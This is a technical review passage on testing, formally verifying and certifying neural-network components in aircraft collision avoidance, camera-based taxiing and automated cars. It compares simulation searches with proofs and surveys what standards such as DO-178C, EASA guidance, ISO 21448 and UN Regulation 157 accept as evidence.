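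The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see. They therefore controlled the simulation only through its random seeds, which they chose with Monte Carlo tree search. The seeds determined how the pilots flew when they had no advice. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models made it impractical to control everything explicitly.

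Lee and colleagues found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. The starting positions already led towards a conflict and the search steered the aircraft closer together, so these are not failure rates. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions between two aircraft.

Several failures resulted from the pilots' reaction time, which was 5 seconds for a first advisory. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those seconds, so the aircraft that was supposed to climb away from the other was below it when it began to climb. In another, the intruder also turned unusually fast, which left less time to react.

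The three-aircraft encounters exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, deciding which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft got contradictory messages, flew at the same vertical rate and nearly collided. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

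Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each system's failures, and found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this delay sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. In much larger random simulations by other researchers, the probability of a near collision was 17 to 54 percent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS.

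### Verified networks that still collide

ACAS Xu's table for turns covers 120 million states. For each state, it holds five scores, one for no advice and one each for a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table.

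The two best advisories often score nearly the same, so a small error in the network's scores can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they favoured the wrong advisory. This raised the network's agreement with the table's turn advice from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. To save computing time, they then replaced the network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft reach the same altitude. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were about 145 near collisions per million with the final networks and 147 with the table.

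Katz, Barrett and colleagues ran the first large test of their solver on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They checked ten properties, each on between 1 and 45 networks. Two properties require that a network never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under certain conditions. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. It also proved, for one network, that an intruder nearby on the left always leads to the advice "strong right". One property failed on 35 of 36 networks, a result the researchers later judged acceptable, and another failed on the only network tested. Five checks ran out of time. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be sound.

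Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop instead. They wanted to prove that two aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, never have a near collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the networks.

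They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are out of range, which gives a possible collision.

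Step 3 would normally require a network verifier. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the network, so that each set of states contains finitely many inputs and they could run the network on each one. They replayed every possible collision they found on the original networks without rounding. If the collision did not occur, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

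The first attempt found real collisions in less than a minute. Many involved a slow aircraft with ACAS Xu and a fast intruder. The aircraft probably had room to avoid each other. An intruder flying at 1,000 feet per second takes about a minute to cover 60,760 feet, and in that time even an aircraft flying at 130 feet per second covers nearly 8,000 feet. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory might prevent one of the collisions.

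These collisions do not contradict anything Reluplex proved. A proof that a network commands a turn when the intruder is ahead does not show that the turn avoids the intruder. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

Each Reluplex property also covers only one decision, while a collision develops over many. After each decision, the aircraft moves and a different network may take over. In one 159-second run, a few seconds before the collision, the advice changed from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs. To exclude collisions, properties of single decisions would have to together establish an invariant, as do the conditions that Teuber and colleagues derive from a dL proof.

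Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower case, in which the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. It applies to the system with rounding, so engineers would have to install the rounding in the aircraft too. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

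### When the verdict depends on the pilot

VerticalCAS, one of the ARCH-COMP problems, is a simplified collision avoidance system with nine small networks that advise on vertical speed. At the start, an intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it, and the two will be close horizontally in 25 seconds. They must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each second for the next ten seconds.

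The pilot may respond to most advisories with one of three accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues report results for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the requirement for the first pilot and falsified it for the second.

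The equations show how small the difference is. Suppose that the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the networks immediately advise the pilot to stop descending, which is consistent with the verdicts for all four initial climb rates. The middle response is then an upward acceleration of 9.4 feet per second squared, and the worst is 8.05:

| Time | Separation, middle response | Separation, worst response |
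|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 111.2 feet | 110.5 feet |
| 2 seconds | 102.8 feet | 100.1 feet |
| 3 seconds | 103.8 feet | 97.7 feet |

The requirement tests only the aircraft's vertical separation. Even the failing run is not yet a near collision, because the aircraft still have 22 seconds before they are close horizontally.

With an initial rate of −19.5, both tools verified both responses. These results do not cover a pilot who mixes the two, because a different response leads to a different altitude, where the networks may give different advice. The original requirement covers every mix, but the organisers allowed tools that cannot efficiently handle all the choices to check just the two fixed strategies.

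### Taxiing by camera

Unlike the collision avoidance networks, which receive a few numbers, TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line. A controller steers according to this estimate. The true distance must never exceed a limit $d$, so that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have analysed this and similar systems. The methods differ mainly in what they substitute for the camera.

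Fremont and colleagues applied Scenic and VerifAI to a taxiing system. A simulator generates the images, so the complete network can run in the loop. A failure found this way matters for the real aircraft if a real camera would produce similar images.

Very large networks make such searches slow. Dreossi and colleagues therefore first replaced the perception network with a simpler function and looked for situations where a perception error would make a safe run unsafe. They then searched for misleading images only in those situations. Mitra and colleagues report that this worked for driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

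Sydney Katz and colleagues wanted a proof for the taxiing controller. They replaced the camera with a generative network, as in the distance-estimation benchmark from the network competition, and used closed-loop tools to analyse the generator and controller together. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so they also measured how well the generator captures the range of plausible images. Later work combined several time steps into one large network, which reduces the over-approximation that builds up from step to step.

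Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with error rates. They ran the network on a set of labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM then computed the probability

$$P_{=?}\big[\mathbf{F}\,(|\text{cte}|>d)\big],$$

where cte is the true distance from the centre line. This assumes that the labelled images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter.

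Even with representative images, the rates are only estimates. Suppose the network reports "right" for 10 of 1,000 images taken left of the centre line, and two such errors in a row steer the aircraft off the taxiway. If errors are independent, the probability of two in a row is about 1 in 10,000. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so that probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 in 10,000. Păsăreanu and colleagues carry such intervals through the calculation. They also use run-time checks to filter out images the network is likely to get wrong.

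A follow-up analysis made no assumptions about images. The model allows the network to give any estimate at any time, and the method computes which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Developers can use the result as a requirement when training or testing the network, or as a monitor during operation. The monitor has to work with the estimates alone, because the aircraft's true position is unknown then.

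Perception contracts, which Zheng and colleagues also propose, limit how far an estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Researchers cannot prove that such a contract holds, so they compare it with data. For automated landing, they narrowed the range of conditions until a contract both fitted the data and guaranteed safety. Within the resulting range of lighting conditions and sun angles, the landing system is safe provided the contract holds.

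A few researchers model the camera geometrically and compute the exact image of an artificial scene made of triangles. One method divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera records identical images, so the network only has to run once per region. This method took about an hour for scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, and a later version scaled much better. Real taxiways are far more complicated than these scenes, and their appearance changes with the weather.

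Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees based on a fixed set of images hold only while the system stays within a narrow range of conditions. Many of the methods also treat each image separately, so they can underestimate the danger of lasting errors, such as those caused by glare in the delivery robot example.

### What each approach missed

Jeannin et al. and Lee et al. both tested a prototype called Run 13. Jeannin et al. checked the whole table, so they found bad advice without needing a simulated encounter to reach the states where it occurs. They could also identify advice that no later advisory would correct. But their model contains only two aircraft, which never turn. The search by Lee et al. found near collisions that involved turns, as well as the coordination flaw among three aircraft. The proof could not have found that flaw because its model cannot represent the special advisory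 that ACAS X gives when there are several intruders.

For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran compared their backward analysis with random simulation under the same assumptions about sensors and flight. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and another 100 batches in which the altitude difference was changing. The equal-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, so random simulation did show that the system was unsafe. The batches with a changing altitude difference averaged 0.07 collisions, so more than nine in ten contained none.

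The random runs also missed collisions in which the aircraft with ACAS Xu flew at high speed. At equal altitude, none of the 150 million runs produced a collision with that aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at 882. With changing altitude, the highest speed was 343 feet per second in the random runs and 964 in the backward analysis. An engineer who relied on the random runs might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

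Random simulation can estimate how often collisions would happen in real traffic if its encounters are realistic, which the backward analysis does not show. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, which included sensor noise and varied encounters, the networks were slightly safer than the table by this measure. Bak and Tran point out that such averages can hide collisions that the system itself causes, such as the one in which it turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path.

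## What evidence do certification standards and regulators accept?

The proof about ACAS X left out turning aircraft, and the search covered only the encounters it simulated. Whoever approves such a system has to judge what the proof and the search together show about its safety. Many industries use a safety case for this, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides one claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

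Suppose the claim is that a car in daylight stops before any stationary obstacle. A simple safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops in time if its brakes manage 4 metres per second squared and its distance estimates are at most 1 metre too long | A theorem in dL |
| The estimates are at most 1 metre too long | 3,000 randomly chosen approaches without a larger error |
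| The brakes manage 4 metres per second squared | Brake tests on wet roads, regular inspections |
| The onboard software behaves like the verified version | Comparisons on the onboard computer |
| All of this stays true in service | A runtime monitor, operating data |

The theorem is about a model, and the other rows connect the model to the car but also limit the strength of the case. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 approaches put the upper bound on the rate of larger errors at 0.1 percent, so the whole case can't support a lower figure, even though the theorem has no exceptions. The theorem does make testing easier, because testers can measure distance errors and braking separately instead of trying every combination of speed and distance. A good reviewer would also notice that the table has no row for the claim that the camera detects every obstacle. An obstacle it misses has no distance estimate.

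Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by operation alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Aviation standards therefore judge software mainly by how its developers specified, wrote and checked it.

### Proofs in ordinary aircraft software

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor) and E (none). At the upper levels, developers refine each requirement into more detailed ones and then into code. They record the links in both directions, which makes it possible to find code that no requirement calls for.

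Developers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code these tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "brake if the obstacle is close and the speed is above 5", this takes three tests: one where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false.

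DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets formal analysis replace some of these tests. A developer can prove that a function meets its detailed requirement for all inputs instead of running it on selected ones. The requirement must be written in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for parts of the A380's software.

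A proof doesn't execute any code, so it produces no coverage figures. DO-333 instead calls for evidence that the analysis covers every requirement, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unreachable parts. Some tests on the real computer are still necessary, because a proof about code cannot show that the hardware behaves as assumed.

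### Why a learned network does not fit

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, explain why this scheme fails for neural networks. Developers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, because people cannot interpret the weights. Coverage is also a poor measure of testing, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent.

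A proof about the network's outputs doesn't need the links to individual weights. Reluplex's proofs about the ACAS Xu networks covered whole regions of inputs without anyone knowing which weights were responsible. But ten such properties leave much of the input space without a requirement, and the network could behave in unintended ways there. Writing the complete requirements that DO-333 calls for is realistic when a network imitates a table or an algorithm, because the original gives the right answer for every input, but a network that reads camera images has no such original.

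### Europe's guidance and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing guidance before approving applications. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, mentions formal methods in connection with two objectives. For robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls them promising but says they appear limited to local evaluations, such as small changes around one input. It also suggests a use that is a search for violations rather than a proof, in which formal methods find misleading inputs that developers can then add to the training data.

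The other objective requires developers to show that converting and optimising the trained network for use on board has not damaged the properties they verified. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. The same paper lists Winograd convolution among the permissible optimisations, if developers confirm that it keeps the network's behaviour unchanged within stated tolerances. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, Winograd convolution produced the most misclassifications that a verifier had ruled out, and a comparison on ordinary test images would probably have missed them.

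Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA initially accepts only networks below levels A and B that were trained offline on labelled examples. Its formal rules are still in preparation. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

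According to EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, an AI tool may not need qualification, the official check that a tool is reliable enough, if something independent fully verifies its output. By that reasoning, a language model could write a proof without being qualified if a trustworthy checker such as Rocq accepts the proof. A network verifier whose verdict nobody checks would have a weaker case for skipping qualification, because such verifiers can produce false proofs, as *SoundnessBench* showed.

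The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are also preparing a joint standard, which they call ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents are due in June 2027. The first version will cover only levels C and D and, according to The Air Current, only frozen models trained by supervised learning. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' outline of the draft, developers must verify the trained model against its requirements, but the outline prescribes no formal method.

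The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the expected error and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. Network verifiers compute bounds on something close to this sensitivity, so developers may be more able to use proofs as evidence under the FAA's approach, although the FAA doesn't explicitly ask for them.

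### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels. But a learned component can be dangerous without any fault. For example, a camera and its software may work as designed and still fail to recognise a person in a raincoat. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise from insufficiencies of the intended function or from foreseeable misuse.

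ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for conditions, such as glare, that trigger dangerous behaviour, and change the system or restrict its use. They then test known scenarios and explore unfamiliar ones in simulation, on tracks and on roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Falsification fits this process well because it finds hazardous scenarios that the developers didn't know about. A proof could show that the system is safe in a family of scenarios within a model, but the standard doesn't require one.

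ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data, build an assurance argument and keep checking that argument after release. The argument can include a proof, but the specification gives proofs no special status.

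UN rules determine whether many countries will approve a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a requirement precise enough to prove. If a slower car cuts in at constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6}+0.35,$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and TTC is the time in seconds until the cars would collide at their current speeds. Multiplying by $v_{\text{rel}}$ turns this into a distance:

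$$d > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2\cdot 6}+0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}.$$

This is the braking car's guard with no acceleration ($A=0$), braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the automated car must avoid hitting any car that cuts in more than 11.8 metres ahead. The formula also avoids the cruise control rule's problem with a third car, because it does not require the impossible when a car cuts in closer.

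A theorem prover could handle this requirement, but approval relies on other evidence. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and documentation, and have the car tested on a track and in real traffic. The UN's wider guidelines for assessing automated driving add a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, and in-service monitoring and reporting. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general and put them forward for adoption in June. The rules would require a safety case and in-service monitoring, which can reveal situations that neither the proofs nor the tests covered.

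### Which date in the EU AI Act applies to machines?

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems include risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. The Act requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, but does not require a proof. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

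The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring. Some of these uses involve physical systems, for example safety components in the operation of road traffic or the water supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already need an independent assessment under product-safety laws listed in the Act. In the version adopted in 2024, these included the medical devices law, which covers insulin pumps.

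Neither date applies directly to cars and aircraft. The Act puts the laws that govern them on a separate list and requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to that article.

### Approved products with a learned component

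The clearest case of regulatory acceptance is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because it poses little risk. It is classified at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) the goal was to test the certification path itself, which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

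Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence, which covers the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved issue paper, which settles how Collins can show that the function meets the rules. At level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor traceability to the code, so the two main difficulties with networks hardly arise. Both difficulties apply at level C and above, where a proof would also be more valuable.

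European approvals may follow a similar path. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approval by the end of 2025, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named traffic detection and runway-overrun warnings as likely candidates. The sources examined show no case in which formal analysis was part of the evidence for approving an aircraft or road-vehicle product with a learned component.

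The closest example is a 2023 research project in which EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. They checked the network's stability, its robustness and some of its intended behaviour. Maintenance staff use the output on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools still needed to scale better.

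Collins has also worked on a formal bound for a network's error on inputs it has never seen. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* contrasts this kind of bound with the usual statistical ones. If the network replaces a known algorithm, the bound can be found by dividing the inputs into small regions and comparing the two outputs' ranges in each. For example, if the network's output in one region lies between 34,800 and 35,300 feet and the algorithm's output lies between 35,000 and 35,200 feet, the two can differ by at most 400 feet in that region. The largest such difference over all the regions bounds the network's error on every input they cover.
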